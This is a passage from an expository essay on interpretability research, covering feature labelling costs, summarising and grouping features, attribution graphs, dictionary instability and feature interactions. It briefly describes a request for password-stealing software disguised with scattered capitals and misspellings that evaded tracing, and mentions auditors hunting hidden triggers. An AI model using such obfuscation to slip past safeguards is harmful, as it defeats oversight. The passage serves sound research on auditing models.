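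About 65% of these features were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. Skipping them would cut the total to about 8,200 hours, or four working years. Skipping them might not be entirely safe, since a feature can look inactive just because the sample lacks its topic. In one autoencoder that Paulo and colleagues studied, 15% of the features were inactive on one collection of text but only 1% on another that was closer to its training data.

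All these features come from a single layer of a model released in 2024. Reading is the quick part of the work, but the researchers in Kim and colleagues' study still took at least 45 seconds on average to judge whether a label was right. At that speed, checking the 11.7 million active features would take one person about 73 working years.

Even if only one label in a thousand leaves out something important, a person who reads all 34 million labels will miss about 34,000 things without knowing where they are. This hardly matters to someone who wants a general impression of what a model represents, but it matters a lot to someone looking for one dangerous behaviour, which could depend on a single thing the labels left out.

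Reading only the labels that apply to one output is more manageable, as with Lipton's decision tree. On average, fewer than 300 features in this autoencoder were active on any one token, and 300 labels take about 13 minutes to read. Reading the labels for a 100-token reply could take up to 21 hours, though a reader could skip the many features that would recur from one token to the next.

### Summaries of summaries

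If there are too many labels to read, a language model could summarise them ten at a time, then summarise the summaries, and so on. Five rounds would reduce 34 million labels to about 340 summaries, which a person could read in a quarter of an hour. But each round removes nine-tenths of the words. Even if each round kept 90% of what matters, only 59% (0.9⁵) would remain after five. To keep 95% over five rounds, each round would have to keep 99%.

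Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried this method on novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then to combine those summaries into summaries of longer stretches, until one summary covered the whole book. People supervised the training by writing summaries and comparing the model's attempts. They did not have to read the whole book, because at each step they needed only the passage or summaries given to the model. Anyone who doubts a sentence in the final summary can trace it back through the earlier summaries to the original text.

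People read 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the model's summaries of them from 1 to 7. About 5% of the summaries got a 6, roughly what human-written summaries got, and about 15% got a 5. Most were clearly worse. Wu and colleagues observed that the summaries often read like a list of events rather than a coherent account of the story.

Some of this loss comes from summarising each part separately. In a detective novel, an unlocked window in chapter two may seem trivial until the last chapter, when we learn that the murderer climbed through it. A summary of chapter two alone would likely omit the window, and no later step could recover it. Similarly, summaries of a network's features could miss that two features which look harmless separately produce something harmful together.

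Newer studies find that language models now write better summaries, with some of the same weaknesses. *BooookScore* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2023) compared merging summaries of a book's parts with reading the book in order and updating a single summary. Merging gave more coherent summaries, but updating kept more detail, which some readers preferred. In *FABLES* (2024), people who had already read 26 recent novels checked 3,158 claims from summaries by several language models. They found false claims, important omissions and too much emphasis on the ends of the books. The researchers also tested language models as checkers, but none could detect the false claims reliably. Automated labelling relies on language models for similar checks.

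Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, point out that merging summaries can amplify statements the model made up, since each step treats the previous summaries as true. Their summaries of novels and legal documents improved when the model was given relevant passages from the original at the merging stage. Doing the same when merging summaries of features would mean going back at every step to the texts that activate the features and to the features' effects on the output.

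Books are also easier to summarise because their passages come in an order the writer chose. Neighbouring passages usually belong together, so a model can merge them without sorting them first. The features of an autoencoder are numbered in no meaningful order, and feature 5,000 may have nothing to do with feature 5,001. Anyone who wants to summarise ten labels in one sentence must first decide which ten belong together.

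## Grouping the parts

A program or a person can decide which features belong together in at least four ways, and they often give different answers.

A program can compare the features' directions. A pattern such as (1, 0, 2) points in a direction in the space of activations, and researchers usually measure how close two directions are by the cosine of the angle between them. For (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 1) the cosine is 3/√10 ≈ 0.95, so these two would probably end up in the same group. For (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0) the cosine is 0.

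Another option is to group features by how often they are active on the same text. This tends to separate features that do the same job in different settings. A feature for the British spelling "colour" and one for the American "color" would rarely be active together, although the two spellings mean the same thing.

A language model can easily group parts by their labels, but any mistake in a label carries over to the group. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe such a mistake from their study of arithmetic in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Based on example texts, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5. It actually belonged to an earlier step in the calculation and was active when the two numbers ended in 6 and 9.

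Finally, features can be grouped because they have similar effects on the output or on later features. The table shows which features each of the four criteria might group with a real feature that is active on text about law and government in Texas. The other features in the table are only plausible guesses.

| Criterion | Likely companions |
|---|---|
| Similar direction | Other features about Texas |
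| Active together | Features for courts, statutes and elections |
| Similar label | Features for law and government in other states |
| Similar effect | Features that make the word "Austin" more likely |

### Thirty-four headings

Suppose we sort the 34 million features of Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder into groups of 100 by a single criterion. That gives 340,000 groups, still far too many to read. Grouping by the hundred again gives 3,400, and a third round gives 34. A person can read 34 headings in under two minutes, but each heading covers a million features, and no one can tell what a million features do from a heading such as "law and government". There are also a trillion pairs of features between any two headings, and any of those pairs might interact.

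The headings could still work as an index. To find one feature, a reader would choose among 34 headings and then among 100 entries on each of three lower levels. Reading these 334 labels would take about 14 minutes. But a tree lists each feature in only one place. If the program files the feature for Texas law under "places", a reader who looks under "law" will not find it. Headings for unfamiliar concepts would also slow readers down, as newly defined concepts did in Lage and colleagues' experiments.

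### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph limits the grouping to the features that contributed to one output. For a particular prompt, it shows which features influenced which others and which influenced the output.

The term "attribution graph" once had a wider meaning. In *SUMMIT*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) drew attribution graphs for whole classes of images, using a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For every image in a class, they recorded which channels (sets of units that respond to the same pattern across an image) were most active and which channels in the previous layer influenced them most, then counted how often each appeared across all the images. The graph for the tench, a kind of fish, contained a feature for hands holding a fish, so the network was partly relying on the people in the photographs. Such a graph is a global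 explanation. It shows what is common across a class, so it may omit what decided an unusual case.

Ameisen and colleagues' method for language models gives a local explanation:

1. Train a stand-in for part of the model. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate what a layer does. It reads what goes into the layer and uses a few active features to produce roughly what comes out. In the cross-layer version, each feature can also contribute to all later layers. The stand-in replaces the layers that process each token separately, but not the attention mechanism.
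2. Run the prompt through the model and correct the stand-in wherever it differs, so that its output matches the model's exactly. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to the input of each later one, by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection. If a feature for Dallas has an activation of 4 and its connection to a feature for Texas has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2. The contributions can simply be added up because the researchers hold the model's attention fixed.
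4. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output, whether directly or through other features.
5. Label the remaining features and merge related ones into supernodes.

The stand-in relies heavily on the corrections in step 2 to match the model. Without them, the best stand-in for a small test model chose the same next token as the model on only half of a set of prompts. The set excluded easy cases, where the model was at least 80% confident.

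Even a short prompt activates many features, because the stand-in model has about a hundred active at each token. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that graphs for short factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B typically contain 600 to 5,000 features. Many of these have routine roles. In an addition problem, for example, some features indicate only that the text contains numbers. Others are near-duplicates, or the same feature active at several neighbouring tokens.

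Pruning a graph's less influential features typically makes it about ten times smaller, while the share of the behaviour it explains falls by about 20%. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report results, including completeness, at different levels of pruning. Completeness is roughly the share of the input to the important features that comes from other features in the graph, rather than from errors and removed features.

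| Features and other nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so people still have to group the nodes before they can follow it.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a stand-in with 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, as a person would, or has memorised the answer.

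The researchers looked at the texts that activate each feature in the graph and merged related features by hand into supernodes. One supernode contained features for Texas, including the one for Texas law and government, because that feature's connection to law makes no difference on this prompt. Other supernodes stood for "Dallas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The features in the two "say" supernodes make the name of a capital, or "Austin" in particular, more likely to come next.

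In the simplified graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both activate "say Austin". "Dallas" also has direct connections to "Austin", so the model seems to use two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

The graph describes the stand-in model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the account by changing activations in the model itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. When "say a capital" was suppressed, the model gave answers that were not capitals. The researchers also found the features for California by running the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed "Texas" in the original prompt and activated "California", the model answered "Sacramento".

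The swap is good evidence for the step through Texas, because the researchers fixed the supernodes before the tests and made a specific prediction. Some other results are weaker evidence than they look. Ameisen and colleagues explain that their procedure nearly guarantees the effect of one feature on the next, since it holds attention fixed and uses the same connections as the graph. The effects further along, especially on the model's answer, are the informative ones. To get visible effects, the researchers often had to push features to negative values instead of switching them off.

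Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours, not counting further tests. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If failures take as long as successes, each success takes four to eight hours, including the failed attempts. They warn that the published cases are a biased sample of successes, and that even these cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

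A common reason for failure is that the important step happens in the attention mechanism, which the graph does not explain. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph shows that this "Sally" comes from the earlier one, but not that the model attended to the earlier one because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, when the model picks the right year from a multiple-choice list, the graph shows it copying the letter of the answer but not how it identified the right year.

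Despite these gaps, other groups have taken up the method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and others.

### Automatic grouping

Reading one graph takes one to two hours, so one person would need between six months and a year to read a thousand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically, by their directions and by their connections in the graph, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

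Birardi and Paulo instead observe how each feature behaves on a few related prompts, which they call probes. For the Dallas prompt, a language model wrote five, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". One feature was most active on "is" in the original prompt, but on the probes it was most active on whichever word came just before "capital", whether "is", "the" or "as". The feature therefore promoted "capital" as the next word and did not represent "is" itself. Birardi and Paulo then use fixed rules to give each feature a role and a name, and they group features that share both into a supernode.

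The method placed 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph into eight supernodes. A person working on the same prompt placed 21 features into five supernodes. The automatic grouping had a completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the human one.

To compare the usefulness of the automatic and human groups, Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the 49 other states, suppressed the features for the right answer and amplified those for Dallas, Texas or Austin. Only the Dallas graph had human groups, so the suppressed features came from the automatic method in both conditions. Amplifying the automatic groups from the Dallas graph changed the answer to "Austin" in 40 cases and amplifying the human groups did so in 38, while random sets of features never did. The difference between 40 and 38 is too small to mean much, so the hundreds of extra features in the automatic groups seem to have added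 little to the 21 that a person had chosen, at least for changing the answer.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to group features. The model writes a label for each feature, forms groups from the labels of the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and then merges or removes groups where necessary. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with 585.

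The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. They also had a language model describe each group, then gave the description to a language model in two tests. In one, the model had to pick the one group member out of ten feature labels. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate a feature in the group.

| Grouping | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph | Finding the member | Finding the texts |
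|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| By GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| By GPT-5 mini, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| At random | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | – | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups did as well as the human ones at finding texts and better at finding members. But the test for members favours groups whose features have similar labels, and GPT-5 mini had formed its groups from labels. People also look at the connections in the graph, and may group features with quite different labels because they play the same role. So the human groups' lower score on that test doesn't show that they described the model less accurately.

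A further test used 100 questions like the one about Dallas. GPT-5 mini identified a group for the intermediate step, such as the state, in 97 of them. It was given the prompt, which may have made these groups easier to find. But suppressing the groups made the right answer less likely, as expected. The method did worse on arithmetic, where Patel and colleagues found its groups too coarse to show the structure that other researchers had already identified.

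Automatic grouping may be most useful for deciding which graphs people should read. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a language model choose the ten most interesting, and read those themselves. Two seemed worthwhile. In one, the text said that a highway "begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. The model being studied continued with "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead.

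### Features that change with the dictionary

All these groups are made of features, and which features exist depends on how researchers trained the autoencoder or transcoder. Its list of features is called a dictionary. As a dictionary grows, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features in larger dictionaries tended to be active on fewer of the prompts.

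A related problem is absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one on some of the inputs the broader one should cover. For example, a feature for American cities can fail to activate on New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. The feature for "sta" that is inactive on "state" seems to be another case. In a large dictionary, a feature familiar from a smaller one may be missing, or may no longer cover everything its label suggests.

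Supernodes partly make up for splitting, since a person can merge all the features that lead to "during". But different features in a supernode will be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism. A smaller dictionary would reduce splitting but capture less of what the model computes.

Training the dictionary again can change its features even if its size stays the same. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues varied the amount of data, comparing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 million and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Only 2% of the features closely matched at 5 million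 tokens, and 29% at 50 million. Yet the autoencoders trained on less data reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that another run would find the same features.

The disagreement may be less serious than it sounds, because different features can describe the same thing. For example, a dictionary containing the pattern (1, 0) can represent the activation (2, 0) as twice that pattern, while a dictionary containing (1, 1) and (1, −1) can represent it as their sum. Both representations are exact. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Gerasimov and others that found something similar in real autoencoders. The features that changed between runs contributed little to the rewriting, and they clustered in regions of the activation space that did reappear from run to run.

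If this holds generally, groups may be more reproducible than their members, and we should trust a claim about a group more than a claim about one feature in it. Researchers could check this by repeating the whole process with a second dictionary and comparing the supernodes.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Grouping treats different things as the same, which may be harmless on the inputs used to form the groups but not on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with small transformers that had learned to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. Given "([", for example, the network has to produce "]" before ")".

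These networks appeared to use a simple method. The first layer computed how deeply nested each position was, and the second used the depth to find the most recent bracket that was still open. The second layer did this by comparing lists of numbers that represented the positions in the text. The researchers simplified these lists either by grouping them into clusters and replacing each list with its cluster's average, or by keeping only the few dimensions along which the lists varied most.

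A simplified version of the network with only four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the full network on sequences whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the full network was still almost always right, but the four-dimensional version often disagreed with it. The clustered version also matched the full network less well on new arrangements. Someone who had studied only the simplified versions would have underestimated how well the network handled new arrangements.

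A simplification can also make a network look more accurate than it is. The full network gives nearly all its attention to one bracket and the rest to a few others. When Friedman and colleagues made it attend to that one bracket alone, its behaviour hardly changed, except on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. On those, the full network was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified one did slightly better. A safety check based on the simplified network would therefore have missed some of the full network's failures.

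The researchers found similar gaps in larger networks trained to continue Java code and then tested on other programming languages. The gaps seemed larger for predictions that depend on one precise piece of information, such as closing a bracket, and smaller where several nearby clues point to the same answer.

Attribution graphs have the same weakness because they are built using transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder could match a model perfectly on its training data but work differently, and so fail on unusual inputs. Training rewards a transcoder for using few features, so it might learn a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" where the model takes two steps. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated fairly well (0.72) with the measured effect of switching off the first feature. But when the researchers changed an activation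 in both the model and the replacement built from transcoders, the gap between their results grew over the following layers.

In one case, somebody disguised a request for password-stealing software with scattered capital letters and misspellings. The model refused, but almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. People trying to trick a model have good reason to write unusual inputs like this one.

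### Groups made for a purpose

One reply to these problems is that groups only have to serve a purpose. They don't have to be the model's own units or the only correct ones. Ameisen and colleagues take this view of supernodes. When the model had to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features were active on "Digital", each for different contexts or ways of writing the word. The researchers merged them because it mattered only that the word starts with D. For a question about digital cameras, they might have kept the three separate.

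Judging a group of features by whether it serves a stated purpose seems reasonable, but it requires evidence that the group does so. In a fair test, researchers would state the purpose and fix the groups in advance, then use the groups to predict what the model will do on new inputs, including unusual ones if the purpose involves them. The groups should also do better than other sets of features of the same size. For example, if an auditor wants a group to detect harmful requests, the test should include disguised requests and count how many the group misses.

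Birardi and Paulo come close to such a test. They applied their method to four kinds of question and checked how often swapping groups changed the model's answer to the intended one. For comparison, they swapped random sets with the same number of features in each layer:

| Question | Pairs tested | Supernodes | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state that contains a given city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
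| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a picture | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The supernodes always did better than random sets, but they usually failed for paintings. Birardi and Paulo can't tell whether the groups, the graphs or the transcoder caused the failures. They also searched for the combination of groups and the strength of change that worked best for each pair. Their percentages therefore show how often some swap of the groups could produce the intended answer. A researcher who had to choose the swap beforehand would probably succeed less often.

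## Checking whether understood parts explain the whole

A correctly labelled group of features can still fail to do what its label suggests, because its effect may depend on which other features are active. Even if every feature in a model had a perfect label and belonged to a sensible group, a person who knew all the labels would still have to find out how the features combine.

A hypothetical model decides whether to approve refunds. Feature A is 1 if the customer has moved house, feature B is 1 if the order was a gift, and each is otherwise 0. A unit in the model adds A and B, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. The model's score is 1 minus twice the unit's output, and the model approves the refund if the score is positive.

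| Active features | Unit's activation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | Approve |
| A only | 0 | 1 | Approve |
| B only | 0 | 1 | Approve |
| Both | 1 | −1 | Refuse |

Switching on both features reverses the decision, but switching on either one alone has no effect. A researcher who starts with both off and tests them one at a time will therefore wrongly expect the pair to have no effect. When both features are active, switching off both raises the score by 2, and so does switching off either one. A researcher who tests only single removals might therefore expect removing both to raise the score by 4.

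Features in real models combine too. *PolySAE* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder with extra terms for combinations of features. In one of its examples, the features for "coffee" and "star" together pick out text about Starbucks, which neither label would suggest.

Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder has 33,554,432 features, which form about 6 × 10¹⁴ possible pairs. A computer that tested a million pairs a second would need 18 years to test them all. The features also form about 6 × 10²¹ possible groups of three, which would take 200 million years to test at the same rate.

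Most of these pairs are irrelevant to any given output. If 300 features are active on a token, they form only 44,850 pairs, which a computer can test. But they form about 4.5 million groups of three, and features active on different tokens can also interact.

### How well the effects of features add up

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far interactions matter in three language models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they did the following:

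1. Find the 16 most active features at one layer and one token.
2. Remove some of the 16 from the activations and leave everything else as it was.
3. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation, and record one number, such as how strongly the model prefers the right form of a verb to the wrong one.
4. Repeat this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets of the 16 features.
5. Use 256 of the results to fit an additive formula, which has one constant and one number for each feature, and test the formula on the other 128.

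The table shows how much of the variation in the model's behaviour the formula failed to predict, as a median over 1,000 prompts:

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Completing a fact | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Naming the person who receives something | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
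| Making a greater-than comparison | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

These are good results for anyone who hopes to understand a model through its features. The features also did better than arbitrary parts. When Ma and colleagues mixed the 16 patterns into 16 others that covered the same activations, the additive formula did worse in all 18 comparisons. For verbs in Mistral-7B, it missed 12% of the variation with the mixed patterns, compared with 2% with the original ones.

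However, Ma and colleagues chose the formula's numbers to fit many combinations at once, separately for each prompt, rather than adding up effects measured one at a time. For the refund model, the best formula of this kind is 1.5 − A − B. It leaves a third of the variation unexplained but gets all four decisions right, whereas adding up the effects of switching on each feature alone gets the last decision wrong. Finding this formula requires seeing what happens when both features are active. The low percentages therefore show that a simple formula often exists for one prompt, but not that a person who had studied each feature separately could have written it.

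A formula that fits well can still get the direction of a change wrong. Depending on the model and behaviour, the formula wrongly predicted whether removing a set of features would raise or lower the score in 5% to 13% of the untested subsets. Adding a number for each of the 120 pairs lowered the error rate in every case, to between 2% and 11%.

The additive formula did worse in early layers, where it missed between 11% and 32% of the variation, probably because more layers remain in which the features can interact. If the rest of the model only computed weighted sums, the effects would add up exactly. The exception was Llama when repeating a name, where the formula missed 20% in the earliest layer tested and 26% in the latest.

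The additive formula did worst when the researchers added features to the model instead of removing them. They took 16 features from earlier work on steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a feature's pattern to its activations. Each feature came from a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B. The model then answered 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects, with 1,024 combinations of these features. The additive formula left 64% of the variation in the overall exam score unexplained, and a formula that included pairs left 39% unexplained. Including pairs reduced the unexplained share from 92% to 57% in chemistry but increased it from 77% to 93% in law, presumably because a formula with 137 numbers had fitted chance variation in the results of only 100 questions.

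It is also unclear how large the unexplained share would be with all of a prompt's active features. On the greater-than comparison in a smaller model, this share rose from 4.6% with six features to 8.7% with 20. In the steering experiment, it rose from 26% to 79% with a similar increase in the number of features.

Rare combinations may also not show up in these percentages. If a reversal required ten particular features to be active together, it would occur in only one of every 1,024 subsets, and a random sample of 384 would miss it about 69% of the time. An auditor looking for a hidden trigger would worry about such cases.

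### The regression with 10,000 features

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, argue that the way parts combine needs its own explanation. Suppose one part of a medical model calculates a risk from age and another part calculates one from blood pressure. We could know this and still not know whether the model adds the two risks, multiplies them or does something more complicated.

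One proposed test for whether a model is explainable requires that somebody can state what every part does and how the parts combine at each step up to the whole model. The intended audience must understand each statement and accept the evidence for it.

A regression with five attributes passes this check easily, because "these five factors add up" describes how they combine. With 10,000 attributes, each coefficient is just as easy to state, and "all 10,000 features combine additively" is still true. But Merry and colleagues consider this sentence empty, since it only repeats that the model is linear. It does not show which attributes matter or why the model made a particular prediction.

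If the 10,000 attributes fell into meaningful groups, such as demographics, laboratory results, medicines and habits, a person could learn how each group works and then how the groups combine. But if a program had generated the attributes, there might be no such groups.

Merry and colleagues criticise the sentence about addition a little too harshly. Ten thousand attributes form about 50 million pairs, and the sentence rules out an interaction in every one of them. Anyone who knows this can use an attribute's coefficient alone to predict the effect of changing that attribute, which nobody can do for the refund model. A person still can't predict the output unaided, because that takes 10,000 multiplications.

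PREDICT is an example of a model that passes this check. About a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use it to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Merry and colleagues sort its 12 attributes into four groups: demographics, biological measurements, behaviour and other illnesses, and treatments. The model also has three interactions, including one between age and diabetes and another between age and blood pressure. These two connect different groups, so they remain after grouping. The model is still readable because a doctor can learn so few interactions as exceptions.

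Merry and colleagues are pessimistic about ordinary neural networks, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. A network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, so about 10¹⁰¹ sets of connections might form a meaningful part. This number doesn't prove much, because researchers don't have to try every set. For example, Nanda and colleagues found the parts of the addition network by looking for waves. Merry and colleagues also say that passing their test is sufficient but not necessary for a model to be explainable.

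### A chip whose workings are known

Researchers can't check whether they have found the right groups in a language model, because nobody knows what the right groups are. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying the MOS 6502, a chip from early computers such as the Apple I. Others had already photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches, connect. A simulation gave the state of every transistor at every moment.

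Engineers explain the chip in levels. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and an arithmetic unit then works on numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording tested whether standard neuroscience methods would recover a similar account. They treated the chip as a brain and three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

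| Analysis | What it found | Why this was misleading or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,560 that all three games need, and 186 that only one game needs | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Comparing transistors with the brightness of the screen | Some that seem to track brightness closely | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
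| Using one region's activity to predict another's | Some real influences between regions | In Pitfall, it missed a known influence on the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | The clock, and the signal for reading or writing memory | These say little about how the chip processes information |

The second analysis resembles switching off features one at a time. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs in order to start is part of some general circuit, such as an adder, and the other two games happened to start without it. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would fit the results for these three games but would not help predict whether a fourth game needs it.

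The chip also shows that studying pairs may not be enough. Jonas and Kording predicted the joint activity of 64 transistors very poorly when they assumed that the transistors act independently, even though the activity of most pairs was only weakly correlated.

Neuroscientists disagreed about how much this proves. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some of the audience at a workshop loved the idea, while others told Jonas that he was attacking a straw man. The critics have a point. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so Jonas and Kording analysed only the first ten seconds after start-up, and they deliberately used each method naively. They write that they would have learned more if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, or had known that it contained adders and looked for them.

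People who study neural networks are in a better position because they can choose any input and usually run follow-up tests, but they seldom know what the equivalent of an adder would be. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) raise a further problem with disabling one part at a time: functions often arise from several interacting parts spread across a system. They therefore compared removing single parts with removing several at once in a small network that plays an arcade game.

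### Weak interactions and narrow interfaces

A more optimistic view is that nearly all possible interactions are too weak to matter. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) tested this by hiding parts of the input in every possible combination. The strongest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduced the language models' outputs with very little error. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) examined 20 randomly chosen inputs and also found that the vast majority of interactions were close to zero across several models and datasets.

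There are theoretical reasons to expect this. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) proves an upper limit on the number of interactions that matter. This limit is usually far below the number of possible interactions, but it is much higher if positive and negative interactions almost cancel. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) explains that the result also depends on the model not relying on combinations of very many inputs.

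These studies concern interactions between parts of the input, not between the internal features that researchers label. A small percentage of the possible interactions can also be a large number. Ten parts of an input have 1,024 possible combinations, so 3% is about 31. With 30 parts, 3% would be 32 million, though the percentage may well fall as inputs get longer. If only one in a million pairs of features in Templeton and colleagues' autoencoder mattered, there would still be 560 million important pairs. Reading a list of them, with ten words for each pair, would take about 200 working years.

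If the important interactions follow a pattern, researchers can find them without testing every combination. Butler (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, observes that when several things interact in a language model, smaller combinations of the same things usually matter too, so a search can start with the small ones. This also worked inside a model, where accounting for interactions between attention heads let the researchers remove more heads than judging each head separately. But such a search could miss two features whose separate effects cancel out on average, as would happen if either feature alone reversed a decision and both together restored it.

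A system with many strong interactions can still be understandable if those interactions stay inside modules. The economist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within modules and only weakly between them. For example, 1,000 parts form 499,500 pairs. If the parts belong to 20 modules of 50, and each module affects the others only through a single number, there are 1,225 pairs to study within each module and 190 pairs of modules, or 24,690 in total. That is about 5% of the original number, and a person can study one module at a time.

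The chip's parts have narrow interfaces, meaning that the rest of the system depends on very little of what happens inside each part. An adder for single binary digits passes on only the result and the digit to carry, so an engineer can use it without thinking about its transistors. Each register holds one byte, and two bytes have only 65,536 possible combinations, so someone could list everything the arithmetic unit does when it adds two registers.

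Engineers design modules like these partly so that people can work on them separately. Ordinary training optimises only for good outputs, so there is less reason to expect narrow interfaces in a neural network. Brains are not designed either, and Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether a brain has a hierarchy of modules like a computer chip does.

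At least one part of a trained network seems to behave like a module. Rabiza describes how Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They sorted the units in its first five layers into families and worked out how these families combine to detect curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow their explanation. The handmade curve detectors responded much like the trained ones. This is a demanding test, because a missing interaction would probably have made the copy behave differently. But it covers only one circuit, and detecting curves is far simpler than writing an answer to a question.

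Rabiza also discusses an objection by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who thinks a map of a program's parts is not enough when the parts are tiny, simple and numerous, as they are in a neural network. Rabiza's answer is to treat features and circuits as the parts. This helps only if they have simpler connections than the units inside them, which researchers would have to establish for each network.

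### What researchers would have to measure

To find out whether a given network is nearly decomposable, researchers would need to measure several things:

1. How strongly features interact when many are active. Ma and colleagues' test would have to include all the active features on a prompt, across different layers and tokens. It should also show whether the unexplained share stops growing as the number of features increases.
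2. How much the weak interactions add up to. Researchers could keep only the strongest interactions and measure how much performance remains. If the strengths decline slowly, the weak ones may matter a great deal in total, like the minor rules in Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compressibility.
3. How much information passes between groups. In the Dallas example, researchers could replace the activations in the "Texas" supernode with those from a prompt about Houston. If the rest of the model needs to know only that the state is Texas, the answer should still be "Austin", and the scores of other possible answers should hardly change.
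4. Whether the same groups, with the same connections between them, also work on new and unusual inputs.
5. How large the worst errors are. This requires a deliberate search for combinations that break the explanation, since a random sample will miss most of the rare ones.

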